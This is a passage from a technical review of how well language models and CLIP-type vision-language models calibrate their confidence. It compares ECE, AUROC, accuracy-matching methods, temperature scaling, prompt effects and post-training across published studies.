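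*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* comes close to showing this effect in practice. It tested eleven instruction-tuned models on ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, asking each for an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. Median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both datasets. The next table gives results for the smallest and largest model of each family.

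| Family | Parameters | Dataset | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 and 14 billion | ARC-Challenge | 33.7 and 91.8 | 49.7 and 2.3 | 0.522 and 0.655 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 and 14 billion | TruthfulQA | 22.4 and 78.5 | 63.1 and 12.9 | 0.477 and 0.629 |
| Llama 3 | 1 and 8 billion | ARC-Challenge | 26.4 and 75.8 | 54.6 and 16.4 | 0.531 and 0.538 |
| Llama 3 | 1 and 8 billion | TruthfulQA | 24.8 and 50.7 | 53.9 and 40.1 | 0.503 and 0.519 |
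| Gemma 3 | 1 and 12 billion | ARC-Challenge | 25.5 and 89.2 | 68.7 and 6.8 | 0.516 and 0.509 |
| Gemma 3 | 1 and 12 billion | TruthfulQA | 23.7 and 67.1 | 67.5 and 26.2 | 0.489 and 0.640 |

Gemma 3's results on ARC-Challenge nearly match the constant-confidence example. Its ECE fell by 62 points while its AUROC stayed near 0.5. Llama 3 shows much the same pattern on both datasets.

Qwen2.5's AUROC, by contrast, rose on both datasets. On the 1,271 ARC-Challenge test questions, it rose from 0.522 to 0.655. That increase is roughly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat better at giving lower confidence to their errors than to their correct answers. Even so, 0.655 is low. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed published results for factual questions and found most AUROC values between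 0.70 and 0.85.

ECE did not fall with every increase in model size. From Qwen2.5-1.5B to Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose from 66.5% to 75.0%, but ECE also rose, from 21.0 to 22.9 points. The 3-billion-parameter model got 25.0% of the questions wrong, so its ECE was close to 25 points, the maximum for an overconfident model with that accuracy.

The correction a model needs also depends heavily on the task. The temperature that minimised ECE for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on ARC-Challenge and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. These temperatures leave a stated confidence of 95% at about 95% on ARC-Challenge but lower it to 58% on TruthfulQA. For Gemma3-4B the temperatures were 3.24 and 57.8, which lower 95% to 71% and 51%. Even the best temperature leaves Gemma3-4B overconfident on TruthfulQA, because it got only 41.2% of the questions right and no temperature can bring a stated confidence from above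 50% to below it.

Across the fourteen combinations of model and task that temperature scaling could in principle correct, a single temperature for everything gave an average ECE of 15.7 points. Using one temperature per task, shared by all models, lowered it only to 15.5. Using a separate temperature for each model on each task lowered it to 7.2, so how much correction a task requires depends on the model.

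A nearly fixed confidence can't explain every result on size. Kadavath and colleagues' largest models had calibration curves close to the diagonal, which requires confidences that vary with accuracy. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found low calibration error in models of very different accuracy, so the frequency of their sampled answers must have changed with accuracy. Nearly fixed confidence is the most serious problem when models state their confidence, because they tend to use a few high, round numbers.

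### Comparing two sizes at equal accuracy

Yang and colleagues tried to separate confidence from accuracy by comparing pairs of models after equalising their accuracy. Across 40 comparisons, the larger a model's advantage in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other model's, with a correlation of −0.67 between the two differences. Some of these comparisons were between reasoning modes of one model rather than between sizes.

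They equalised accuracy in three ways:

- Weighting makes the more accurate model's wrong answers count for more and its right answers for less, until its weighted accuracy equals the other model's. To bring Qwen2.5-72B from 71.6% down to 49.0%, each right answer counts as 0.68 and each wrong answer as 1.80.
- Shared outcomes keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong.
- Shared answers collects the answers of both models, and each model then states its confidence in every one of them.

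The results below are for stated confidence on the two largest datasets. Each cell gives the smaller model first.

| Pair and dataset | Accuracy | ECE, unadjusted | ECE, weighted | ECE, shared outcomes | ECE, shared answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, MMLU-Pro | 49.0, 71.6 | 44.8, 23.0 | 44.8, 43.6 | 28.3, 28.0 | 34.2, 31.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, MMLU-Pro | 31.6, 57.6 | 57.3, 28.5 | 57.7, 40.2 | 49.4, 34.1 | 47.5, 28.5 |
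| Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, TriviaQA | 41.4, 71.7 | 32.8, 20.6 | 32.8, 40.0 | 27.0, 27.6 | 28.4, 18.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, TriviaQA | 59.9, 79.1 | 29.9, 18.9 | 29.9, 29.5 | 18.3, 18.3 | 23.6, 18.8 |

Without adjustment, the larger model has a clear advantage in all four rows. Weighting and shared outcomes remove almost all of this advantage in two rows and about half of it for Llama 3.1 on MMLU-Pro. For Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, the larger model is 7 points behind after weighting.

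The shared answers give the larger model the advantage in every row. Two models that always stated 90% would have the same ECE on this test, because both judge the same answers. A fixed confidence combined with higher accuracy therefore can't produce these differences. (The Llama 3.1 result on MMLU-Pro needs checking, because the 70-billion-parameter model has exactly the same ECE with and without the adjustment.)

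Larger size looks less beneficial when confidence is measured in other ways. Yang and colleagues also measured confidence by how often ten sampled answers agreed, and by this measure the smaller model had the lower ECE on the shared answers in all four rows.

The weighted figures for the paper's third pair of sizes, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, are unreliable. They are identical to the figures from a separate comparison of low and high reasoning effort, in which the weighting brought the two sizes to different accuracies (74.8% and 85.2% on MMLU-Pro). This pair makes up a third of the paper's size comparisons, in which up to 53% of the rankings reversed, depending on the adjustment and the kind of confidence.

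Many of the reversals are also uncertain. When sizes and reasoning modes are counted together, at least one adjustment reversed the ECE ranking in 86 of 120 cases. The 95% confidence intervals of both the original and the reversed difference excluded zero in only 31 of those 86.

### Why matching by outcome can mislead

Weighting answers to match accuracy and selecting questions with shared outcomes both depend on which answers were right, so they can make perfectly calibrated models look miscalibrated. For example, suppose a large model always reports 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, while a small one always reports 50% and is right 50% of the time. Both have an ECE of zero. Weighting the large model's answers to bring its accuracy down to 50% raises its ECE to 30 points, while the small model's ECE stays at zero.

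Now suppose that the large model is right whenever the small one is. Both models are then right or both wrong on 70% of the questions, and they are right on 71% of those. On this subset, the large model has an ECE of 9 points and the small one has an ECE of 21. The two methods therefore rank the models in opposite orders, even though neither model is worse calibrated than the other.

Selecting cases by their outcome can make a worse forecast look better, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated a quantity and compared an ideal forecast of it with one that was always 2.5 units higher. Over all cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the ideal forecast and 6.96 for the biased one. Among the largest 5% of outcomes, the error was 2.12 for the ideal forecast and only 1.61 for the biased one.

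The advantage vanishes in the weighted column, so the unadjusted difference is not enough to prove that size changes confidence, though the weighted result does not prove that size leaves it unchanged. The shared-answer test is the best of the three because it keeps every answer, right or wrong. But it measures how well a model judges a proposed answer, and a model that knows more is likely to be better at that.

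### Three models on the questions where they agree

*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* used the shared-outcome method with three models at once: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Phi-4 (14 billion parameters). All three were right on 780 science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro and all three were wrong on 656, so each had an accuracy of 54.3% on these 1,436 questions. The Brier score rose with size, with a large increase from 8 to 12 billion parameters and a smaller one from 12 to 14 billion.

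On the full test set, the order was reversed. With confidence measured after the answer, Brier scores fell from 0.423 for Llama to 0.387 for Gemma and 0.265 for Phi-4, while accuracy rose from 36.6% to 52.6% and 68.0%. Larger size therefore appeared to help on the full test set, but was a disadvantage when accuracy was equal.

This is weak evidence that larger models are worse calibrated. The comparison covers only three models, each from a different developer, and the largest is less than twice the size of the smallest. Differences in training data could easily produce the same order. As the researchers acknowledge, requiring agreement also tends to leave the easiest and hardest questions, so the result is little evidence about questions of medium difficulty, where a good confidence estimate is most useful.

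Another problem is that the confidence came from a linear probe trained on each model's activations for easy questions, which every model answered with over 90% accuracy. A stronger model probably makes fewer mistakes on such questions, which leaves its probe fewer errors to learn from. When the researchers trained probes on versions of the models that they had deliberately made less certain, the Brier score no longer rose consistently with size. The trend may therefore come from how the probes were trained rather than from the size of the models.

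### AUROC in larger and more accurate models

AUROC avoids part of the problem because it does not depend on the proportion of right answers, as long as the confidences on right and wrong answers stay the same. Tao, Dong and colleagues found that AUROC rose with size in the Qwen3 series, as it did in Qwen2.5 above. *SELFDOUBT* (2026), which proposes a confidence measure for reasoning models, reports that it rose from 0.77 for Qwen3-4B to 0.84 for GPT-OSS-120B, though less steadily with some other measures.

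The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) concludes that studies generally find a link between size and models' ability to monitor their own answers. It warns that the evidence comes mostly from models below 9 billion parameters and from commercial models of undisclosed size.

Accuracy alone does not bring a better AUROC. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, compared four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on TriviaQA, using token probability as confidence. Gemma-2-9B was the most accurate, at 62.7%, and had the lowest AUROC, 0.760. The pretrained-only Llama-3-8B was the least accurate, at 47.8%, and had the highest, 0.847. Cacioli also measured how much of the uncertainty about correctness the confidence removes:

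$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\ \text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

Here $H$ is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, and $I$ is how much knowing the model's confidence reduces that uncertainty. The ratio is 0 when the confidence is the same for every answer. It was 0.15 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.30 for the pretrained-only Llama-3-8B.

These results are too weak to show that more accurate models are worse at this. With only four models, a rank correlation as strong as the one on TriviaQA (−0.80) would arise by chance one time in three, and the correlation on Natural Questions was zero.

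### What a sound comparison of sizes needs

A comparison should report average confidence and accuracy separately, or at least the signed gap between them, so that readers can see which moved. It should also report AUROC and the number of wrong answers used to compute it. In a small medical test, *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) could not compute an AUROC for one model that made no errors. On the same test, GPT-4.1 mini was more accurate than GPT-4.1 nano but had a lower AUROC (0.786 against 0.873).

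Calibration results should also include log loss or the Brier score. Chidambaram and Ge (2024) show in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* that trivial corrections can appear to match the best methods when a paper reports only calibration error and accuracy.

To match accuracy fairly, researchers can choose questions by a difficulty rating fixed in advance, giving the larger model harder ones until both models are right equally often. This avoids choosing questions based on whether the models answered them correctly. Following Lerch and colleagues' analysis, researchers can instead group answers by confidence. For example, they can compare the share of correct answers among those each model gave with 90% confidence.

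Grading errors can distort all of these measures. Cacioli's first automatic grader missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mainly when the right answer was inside a longer sentence. Correcting this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by 13.3 points and lowered its AUROC from 0.855 to 0.792. Before the correction, the four models' ranking by accuracy was the exact reverse of their ranking by how informative their confidence was. After it, the reversal was no longer exact. In the eleven-model study's version of TruthfulQA, the correct option always came first, so a model that always chose the first letter would have scored 100%. The study shuffled the options before testing.

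Confidence intervals matter most when models are close to calibrated. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) found in simulations that the small-sample bias of ECE is worse for better-calibrated models, which could hide an improvement with size. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three kinds of confidence with ECEs between 3.6 and 4.3 points. The confidence interval for the largest difference ran from −1.6 to 2.7 points, so the ECEs do not establish a ranking. However, on a component of the Brier score that measures how well confidence sorts answers into groups of different accuracy, one of the three did more than twice as well as another.

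These intervals usually come from resampling the test questions, so they leave out the variation between training runs. Repeated fine-tuning can measure much of that variation in models like T5 and RoBERTa. Repeating the pretraining of a large language model is far more expensive, and developers usually publish one run per size. The closest available substitute is therefore a trend that holds over many sizes in several model families.

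## Why CLIP models differ from supervised classifiers and from one another

Several groups have trained the same image encoders on different collections of captioned images and published the resulting CLIP models, which lets researchers compare the effects of pretraining data and encoder size. Changing the data alters the calibration error more than changing the encoder size does, mostly by shifting all confidences up or down. The confidences also depend on what users do after pretraining, including which class names they supply.

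### How the list of class names sets the confidence

A supervised classifier has a fixed list of classes, and its training loss acts directly on their probabilities. Zero-shot CLIP has no list until a user writes one. By CLIP's softmax formula, with image vector $v$, text vectors $t_j$ and $t_k$ and multiplier $s$, the ratio between the probabilities of two classes is

$$\frac{p_j}{p_k} = e^{\,s\,[\cos(v,\,t_j)\,-\,\cos(v,\,t_k)]}$$

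The standard multiplier for similarities in zero-shot use is 100, as Levine, Pikus and colleagues note in *Enabling Calibration in the Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023). At that value, a class whose similarity is 0.01 below the highest gets 37% of the top class's probability.

Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.28 with "dog", 0.275 with "fox", 0.25 with "wolf" and 0.20 with "car". The prediction is "dog" for every list of labels below, but its confidence varies widely. The last column shows the effect of a temperature of 1.55, which lowers the multiplier from 100 to about 65.

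| Class names supplied | Confidence in "dog" | Confidence at a temperature of 1.55 |
|---|---|---|
| dog, car | over 99.9% | 99% |
| dog, wolf, car | 95% | 87% |
| dog, fox, wolf, car | 60% | 53% |
| dog, wolf and 998 names with a similarity of 0.20 | 72% | 15% |

A single competing name that scores almost as high as the top one lowers the confidence a great deal, and so do hundreds of low-scoring names together. The same temperature lowers confidence by 8 points for the three-name list and by 57 points for the thousand-name list, so one temperature may not suit every list.

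CLIP's pretraining loss is computed over the captions in a training batch, so even a model perfectly calibrated at matching images with those captions could be miscalibrated over ten or a thousand class names. The multiplier of 100 may not be the best one even for captions, because Radford and colleagues capped it at that value during training, and a higher value might have given a lower loss.

### Whether zero-shot CLIP is well calibrated

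Minderer and colleagues found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy, but Levine and colleagues found it miscalibrated. Levine's group tested nine publicly available models, none from OpenAI, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the scene photographs of SUN397. The table gives the average ECE over the three datasets.

| Image encoder | Pretraining images | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, temperature fitted on ImageNet | ECE, temperature fitted on the dataset itself |
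|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 400 million (LAION) | 4.7 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| ViT-B/32 | 2 billion (LAION) | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 400 million (LAION) | 6.3 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2 billion (LAION) | 4.7 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | 400 million (LAION) | 6.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 2 billion (LAION) | 3.2 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | 2 billion (LAION) | 3.7 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 15 million (YFCC) | 26.7 | 7.6 | 2.6 |
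| ResNet-50 | 12 million (CC) | 26.6 | 6.2 | 3.3 |

The disagreement over the transformers is mostly about what to compare CLIP with. Minderer and colleagues compared it with other networks of similar accuracy, among which an uncorrected ECE of 3 to 7 points is unremarkable. Levine and colleagues compared it with what a simple correction can achieve, and by that standard the same ECE is poor.

The two groups also tested different models, which can be miscalibrated in opposite directions. OpenAI's CLIP was underconfident on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes*. Levine and colleagues plotted ECE against temperature for two of their models and found the lowest ECE at temperatures of about 1.55 and 1.35. Both are above 1, so those models were overconfident.

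*A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 51 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 ImageNet classifiers. On a plot of calibration error against accuracy, CLIP models trained on OpenAI's data formed a separate cluster from those trained on LAION, an open collection of web images. The CLIP models trained on an 80-million-image subset of LAION were much worse calibrated than ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Tu and colleagues note that Minderer and colleagues had tested mainly OpenAI's models, so CLIP's reputation for good calibration came from one source of training data.

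### Pretraining data and encoder size

An extended version of that study, *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024), reports figures for each encoder separately. The figures are averaged over ImageNet and six related test sets, which include sketches and deliberately difficult photographs, and rounded to whole points. The second ECE value in each pair was measured after temperature scaling on ImageNet.

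| Pretraining collection | ViT-B/16, accuracy | ViT-B/16, ECE | ViT-L/14, accuracy | ViT-L/14, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 59 | 6, then 6 | 72 | 6, then 5 |
| LAION-400M | 61 | 13, then 5 | 68 | 17, then 6 |
| LAION-2B | 64 | 13, then 5 | 72 | 11, then 4 |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 67 | 9, then 8 | 76 | 9, then 6 |
| DFN-2B | 70 | 12, then 7 | 78 | 7, then 4 |

Changing the collection while keeping the same encoder changes the uncorrected ECE by up to 7 points for ViT-B/16 and 11 for ViT-L/14. Moving to the larger encoder while keeping the same collection changes it by between −5 and +4 points, with an average change close to zero. The larger encoder is more accurate in every row. Levine and colleagues found similar results. ECE rises with encoder size among their LAION-400M models but shows no trend among their LAION-2B models.

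Temperature scaling removes most of the difference between collections, leaving errors of 5 to 8 points for ViT-B/16 and 4 to 6 for ViT-L/14. The collection therefore mainly affects the overall level of confidence. After scaling, ViT-L/14, the larger encoder, has the lower error in four of the five rows, by 1 to 3 points.

OpenAI's training set and LAION-400M each contain about 400 million images, so the amount of data cannot explain the difference between the models trained on them. The content of the data may explain it, but the developers also used different training settings. Several LAION models, according to their names, used batches of 79,000 or 88,000 pairs, more than twice OpenAI's 32,768. Differences between models trained on different datasets, like differences between architectures, may therefore partly reflect other training choices.

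CLIP models trained on more LAION images generally have lower calibration error. Levine and colleagues tested three encoders with both 400 million and 2 billion images, and the larger set lowered ECE by 0.8 points for ViT-B/32, 1.7 for ViT-B/16 and 3.5 for ViT-L/14. The two ResNet-50 models trained on 12 and 15 million images had far higher ECE. Their architecture is probably not the main reason, because OpenAI's ResNet-50 has an ECE of only 8 points in the extended study, on mostly harder test sets.

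Small collections may do badly because their images are repeated more often in training. *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) lists three models trained on the 80-million-image subset. Their names indicate 34 billion training samples, which would mean about 425 passes through the images. The names of the LAION-400M models indicate 32 passes, and those of some LAION-2B models about 17. If the models in *A Closer Look* were the same ones, the poor calibration of those trained on small collections fits the argument that a network grows overconfident once it has fitted its training set. The larger benefit of extra data for larger encoders also fits. But the smaller collections were also repeated more, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of repetition from that of the number of images.

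Filtering a collection for quality improves accuracy more reliably than calibration. Both encoders have lower uncorrected calibration error when trained on the filtered MetaCLIP-400M than on LAION-400M. But filtering CommonPool, another web collection, raised the ECE of a ViT-B/16 from 6 to 11 points and that of a ViT-L/14 from 3 to 8, while accuracy rose in both cases. The unfiltered ViT-L/14 had the lowest uncorrected calibration error of all the models in that comparison.

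### One temperature per model

Levine and colleagues fitted a temperature for each model on ImageNet, with the prompt "a photo of" before each class name, and used it for all other datasets and prompts. This lowered the ECE of all nine models. Each model's best temperature hardly depended on the dataset or prompt, although the number of classes ranged from 10 to 1,000. A temperature fitted on the test dataset's own labels still did better.

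The study of what matters for calibration extended this to 35 vision-language models. A temperature fitted on CIFAR-10's ten classes lowered the models' calibration error on sketches and other renditions of ImageNet objects. A temperature fitted on broad categories such as "bag" also lowered the error when the test used narrow ones such as "backpack". Using more than 40 to 50 labelled images to fit the temperature didn't reduce the error further, even for tasks with 345 or 1,000 classes, where most classes had no example. This is plausible because temperature scaling estimates only one number. Vector scaling, which estimates many more, needed about 5,000 images.

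Tu and colleagues found that vision-language models were not consistently better calibrated than ImageNet classifiers before temperature scaling. After scaling, the average ECE was 5 points for the vision-language models and 15 for the ImageNet classifiers, whose error had risen. A likely reason is that many ImageNet classifiers are underconfident on ordinary photographs. A temperature that raises their confidence on photographs makes them overconfident on sketches, which they often misclassify. The web images used to train CLIP probably include many sketches, so sketches differ less from its training data.

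The researchers also calibrated models without real labelled images. GPT-3, a language model, wrote descriptions of each class, and the image generator Stable Diffusion turned them into pictures. With one picture per narrow class, average ECE on four groups of sketches fell from 17 to 7 points. Average confidence and accuracy still differed by 6.4 points after the correction, so almost all the remaining error was in the overall level of confidence, and a better-fitting temperature could have removed it. For one group, 17 categories of living things, ECE fell only from 22 to 12.

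A single temperature per model may not calibrate OpenAI's models across datasets. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 was underconfident on CIFAR-100 but not on ImageNet, so a temperature fitted on ImageNet would be close to 1 and leave the calibration error on CIFAR-100 almost unchanged. Levine and colleagues tested no OpenAI models, and only four of the models in the larger study came from OpenAI, so its averages could hide such a case.

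### Prompt wording

The phrase around each class name affects the text vectors. *C-TPT* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) tested 80 phrases with OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on photographs of car models. Many phrases gave similar accuracy but clearly different ECE. The image vectors were the same for every phrase, so the difference had to come from the text vectors.

The researchers measured how widely the class texts spread around their average:

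$$\text{spread} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\bigl\lVert\, t_k - \bar t\,\bigr\rVert$$

Here $N$ is the number of classes and $\bar t$ is the mean of their text vectors. Among phrases whose accuracy was within 3% of the best on each dataset, those with more widely spread text vectors tended to have lower ECE. The correlation between spread and ECE averaged −0.70 for a ResNet-50 encoder and −0.76 for ViT-B/16.

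The probability formula does not by itself explain this correlation. The scores of two classes can differ by at most $s$ times the distance between their text vectors. If that distance is 0.02, the scores differ by at most 2, and confidence in a two-class task cannot exceed 88%. Spreading the vectors out raises this limit, which should help an underconfident model and harm an overconfident one. Yoon and colleagues nevertheless use a wider spread to counter overconfidence. The correlation is evidence that spread is a useful signal, but its cause is unclear.

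On broader test sets, prompts matter less than pretraining data. The extended study by Tu and colleagues compared seven sets of prompts, including several written by language models. Across these sets, ECE ranged from 5 to 7 points for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and from 8 to 10 for its ResNet-50. Most of the machine-written prompts left accuracy about the same or raised it slightly, and they did not clearly improve calibration. In the 35-model study, a temperature fitted with one prompt also worked for others, so users do not need to refit it each time they change the wording.

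### Prompt tuning, adapters and fine-tuning

Prompt tuning replaces the phrase with adjustable vectors. One version, test-time prompt tuning, adjusts them separately for each unlabelled test image by minimising the entropy of the class probabilities. Entropy is lowest when one class has all the probability, so minimising it rewards high confidence whether or not the answer is right. Yoon and colleagues found that test-time prompt tuning raised both accuracy and calibration error. Their method adds a reward for spreading out the text vectors, which reduced calibration error without using labels. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) instead uses forms of temperature scaling during test-time tuning, and reports better calibration with competitive accuracy.

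Prompt tuning on labelled images does not always have this effect. In the extended study, CLIP stayed well calibrated with two such methods (CoOp and PromptSRC) and with Tip-Adapter, which adds a small module built from labelled examples. In the 35-model study, a ViT-B/16 with prompts tuned on 16 ImageNet photographs per class had an ECE of 3.2 to 3.6 points on sketches. A temperature fitted with a single ordinary phrase lowered it to 0.7.

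The two versions of the CLIP robustness study appear to disagree about how fine-tuning the image encoder on ImageNet affects calibration. *A Closer Look*, the earlier version, reports higher accuracy and "lower calibration error", while the extended version reports higher accuracy and higher calibration error on every test set. The earlier wording is almost certainly a slip, because it appears under a heading that describes a trade-off between calibration and accuracy. The text also goes on to mention that some fine-tuned models were better calibrated than their zero-shot counterparts, which would be redundant if fine-tuning generally improved calibration. Both versions also find that zero-shot CLIP is better calibrated than fine-tuned CLIP after temperature scaling.

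The fine-tuning method affects calibration. Two methods designed to preserve CLIP's robustness raised calibration error slightly, and temperature scaling then corrected it. One trains a new output layer before the rest of the network, and the other averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning. Contrastive fine-tuning, which matches images with class texts using the same kind of loss as CLIP's pretraining, left the models overconfident even after temperature scaling. Keeping the form of the pretraining loss is evidently not enough to preserve calibration when the data changes from hundreds of millions of varied captions to one labelled dataset.

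### SigLIP and other successors

SigLIP, a later model of the same type, replaces the softmax in pretraining with a separate yes-or-no decision for each image and text. *BiCLIP* (2026) gives its score as

$$z_k = s\,\cos(v,t_k) + b$$

where SigLIP learns both the multiplier $s$ and the bias $b$. In training, a sigmoid function turns each score into the probability that the image and text belong together. These probabilities need not sum to one over a list of classes, because an image may match several texts or none.

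SigLIP's own probabilities can be very poor class probabilities. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) tested a method that collects classes until their combined probability reaches a target. The method collected an average of 568 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes using SigLIP's own probabilities, but only about five after a softmax over the scores. Researchers therefore usually apply a softmax to SigLIP as well. This cancels the bias, which is the same for every class, and the confidence again depends on the multiplier and the list of names.

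Evidence on whether SigLIP is worse calibrated than CLIP is mixed. *Language as a Label* (2025), a small study of everyday postures, found SigLIP worse calibrated than two CLIP-type models when all three used the same temperature. It attributes this to SigLIP's training, which scores each class independently. But Levine and colleagues found that the right temperature differs between models, so using the same one for all three is not a fair test.

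The extended study gives each model its own temperature:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 (OpenAI) | 59 | 6 | 6 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 68 | 8 | 5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 72 | 6 | 5 |
| SigLIP ViT-L/16 | 75 | 7 | 4 |
| ViTamin-L | 79 | 21 | 17 |

SigLIP's calibration error is 1 to 2 points higher than that of OpenAI's CLIP before temperature scaling and 1 point lower afterwards. The study describes SigLIP as weak on calibration in one place and as having low calibration error in another, and differences this small could support either description. SigLIP was also trained on different data, so its loss function may not be the cause of these differences. ViTamin-L, the most accurate model in the table, has by far the highest calibration error, and temperature scaling reduces it only slightly.

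### Medical images

Medical images test CLIP on material that is rare in its pretraining data. *MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) compares four of OpenAI's CLIP models with four models already trained on medical images and text. The table covers four sets of retinal photographs, which the models graded for diabetic eye disease. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE. The middle column shows results after prompt tuning with 16 images per class. For the last column, the researchers tuned the models on one set and tested them on the other three.

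| Model | Zero-shot | Tuned and tested on the same set | Tuned on one set, tested on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 11.2, 25.9 | 68.1, 3.9 | 43.6, 15.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 8.6, 24.3 | 69.2, 4.4 | 32.9, 33.7 |
| MedCLIP | 9.5, 11.8 | 59.8, 6.7 | 52.7, 24.0 |
| BioMedCLIP | 57.1, 12.8 | 67.5, 3.9 | 59.5, 15.1 |

Zero-shot CLIP is less accurate here than random guessing among five grades. Its confidence in its top grade is always at least 20%, so ViT-B/16, with an accuracy of 8.6%, must be overconfident. BioMedCLIP, which was trained on 15 million biomedical images with text, is much more accurate but still has a zero-shot calibration error of 13 points.

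Tuning lowers the error to between 3 and 7 points for all eight models, but part of this improvement has little value. In one of the four sets, up to 74% of the photographs show no disease. After tuning, the models classify 73.7% to 74.6% of that set correctly, with an ECE of 1.4 to 3.3 points. A program that always answered "no disease" with 74% confidence would do about as well.

Sharifdeen and colleagues conclude that medical pretraining generally improves calibration but does not guarantee it. They have strong evidence that it is no guarantee. MedCLIP and BioMedCLIP both had medical pretraining, but on chest X-rays their ECEs after tuning are 24.0 and 7.8 points. The general improvement depends on the choice of methods, because they average over seven ways of tuning and correcting the models. With ordinary prompt tuning on retinal photographs, the average ECE is 4.6 points for the four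 CLIP models and 4.4 for the four medical models.

Murugesan and colleagues proposed two of the seven methods in 2024. Both keep the tuned model's logits close to their zero-shot range. This should limit the overconfidence that tuning can cause, but it works poorly when the zero-shot model was bad. One method raised the tuned ViT-B/16's error from 4.4 to 26.5 points on familiar sets, but lowered it from 33.7 to 15.8 on unfamiliar ones. Some of the other results for these methods need checking, since MedCLIP and BioMedCLIP have identical figures on all four retinal sets.

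The choice of tuning method had a larger effect than the choice of model. With one CLIP model and the retinal photographs, average ECE ranged from about 4 points for the best prompt-tuning methods to about 23 for the worst, while their accuracies differed much less. The researchers also could not pick the best correction in advance. In 30 tests, they ranked the methods by ECE on the tuning data and again on data from elsewhere. The correlation between the two rankings averaged −0.06 and was never significantly positive.

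## Post-training and the choice of confidence measure

Two 2025 studies appear to disagree about how post-training affects calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* reports that training on preferences or rewards can break calibration, while Tao, Dong and colleagues report that post-trained and reasoning versions of Qwen3 have lower expected calibration error (ECE). Much of the disagreement is explained by differences in how the studies measured confidence and whether the model reasoned before answering.

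### Three readings of one answer

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it correctly writes "Canberra". There are three common ways to read its confidence.

Token probability measures confidence using the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. If "Canberra" takes two tokens with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.98, the confidence is their product, 0.49. Some researchers use the geometric mean instead, so that long answers don't automatically get low confidence.

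Sampled-answer confidence is the share of a model's repeated answers to a question that have the same meaning. If 31 of 50 samples mean Canberra, 15 mean Sydney and 4 mean Melbourne, the confidence in Canberra is 62%. This is higher than 49% because it also counts wordings such as "It's Canberra".

Stated confidence is the number or phrase the model gives when asked how sure it is.

| Reading | Calculation | Confidence |
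|---|---|---|
| Token probability, product | 0.50 × 0.98 | 49% |
| Token probability, geometric mean | √0.49 | 70% |
| Sampled-answer confidence | 31 of 50 | 62% |
| Stated confidence | The model writes "95%" | 95% |

Suppose a model has a sampled-answer confidence of 62% and a stated confidence of 95% on a set of questions. If it answers 62% of them correctly, its sampled-answer confidence is calibrated and its stated confidence is 33 points too high. When the model chooses a lettered option without reasoning first, its answer is a single token, so token probability and sampled-answer confidence are nearly equal.

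Post-training may affect token probabilities, the frequency of each answer among samples, and stated confidence differently. Pretraining directly shapes token probabilities, and therefore how often each answer appears among the samples. A model that has only been pretrained predicts a number after the word "Confidence" as it would any other text.

### GPT-4 and other early evidence

The best-known early result comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On a subset of MMLU, the probabilities that the pretrained GPT-4 model gave to the answer letters had an ECE of 0.7 percentage points, which rose to 7.4 after post-training.

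A post-trained model could still be much better calibrated than its predecessor. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared medical exam answers to which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had assigned a token probability of about 0.96. GPT-4's answers were right 93% of the time, and GPT-3.5's only 55%.

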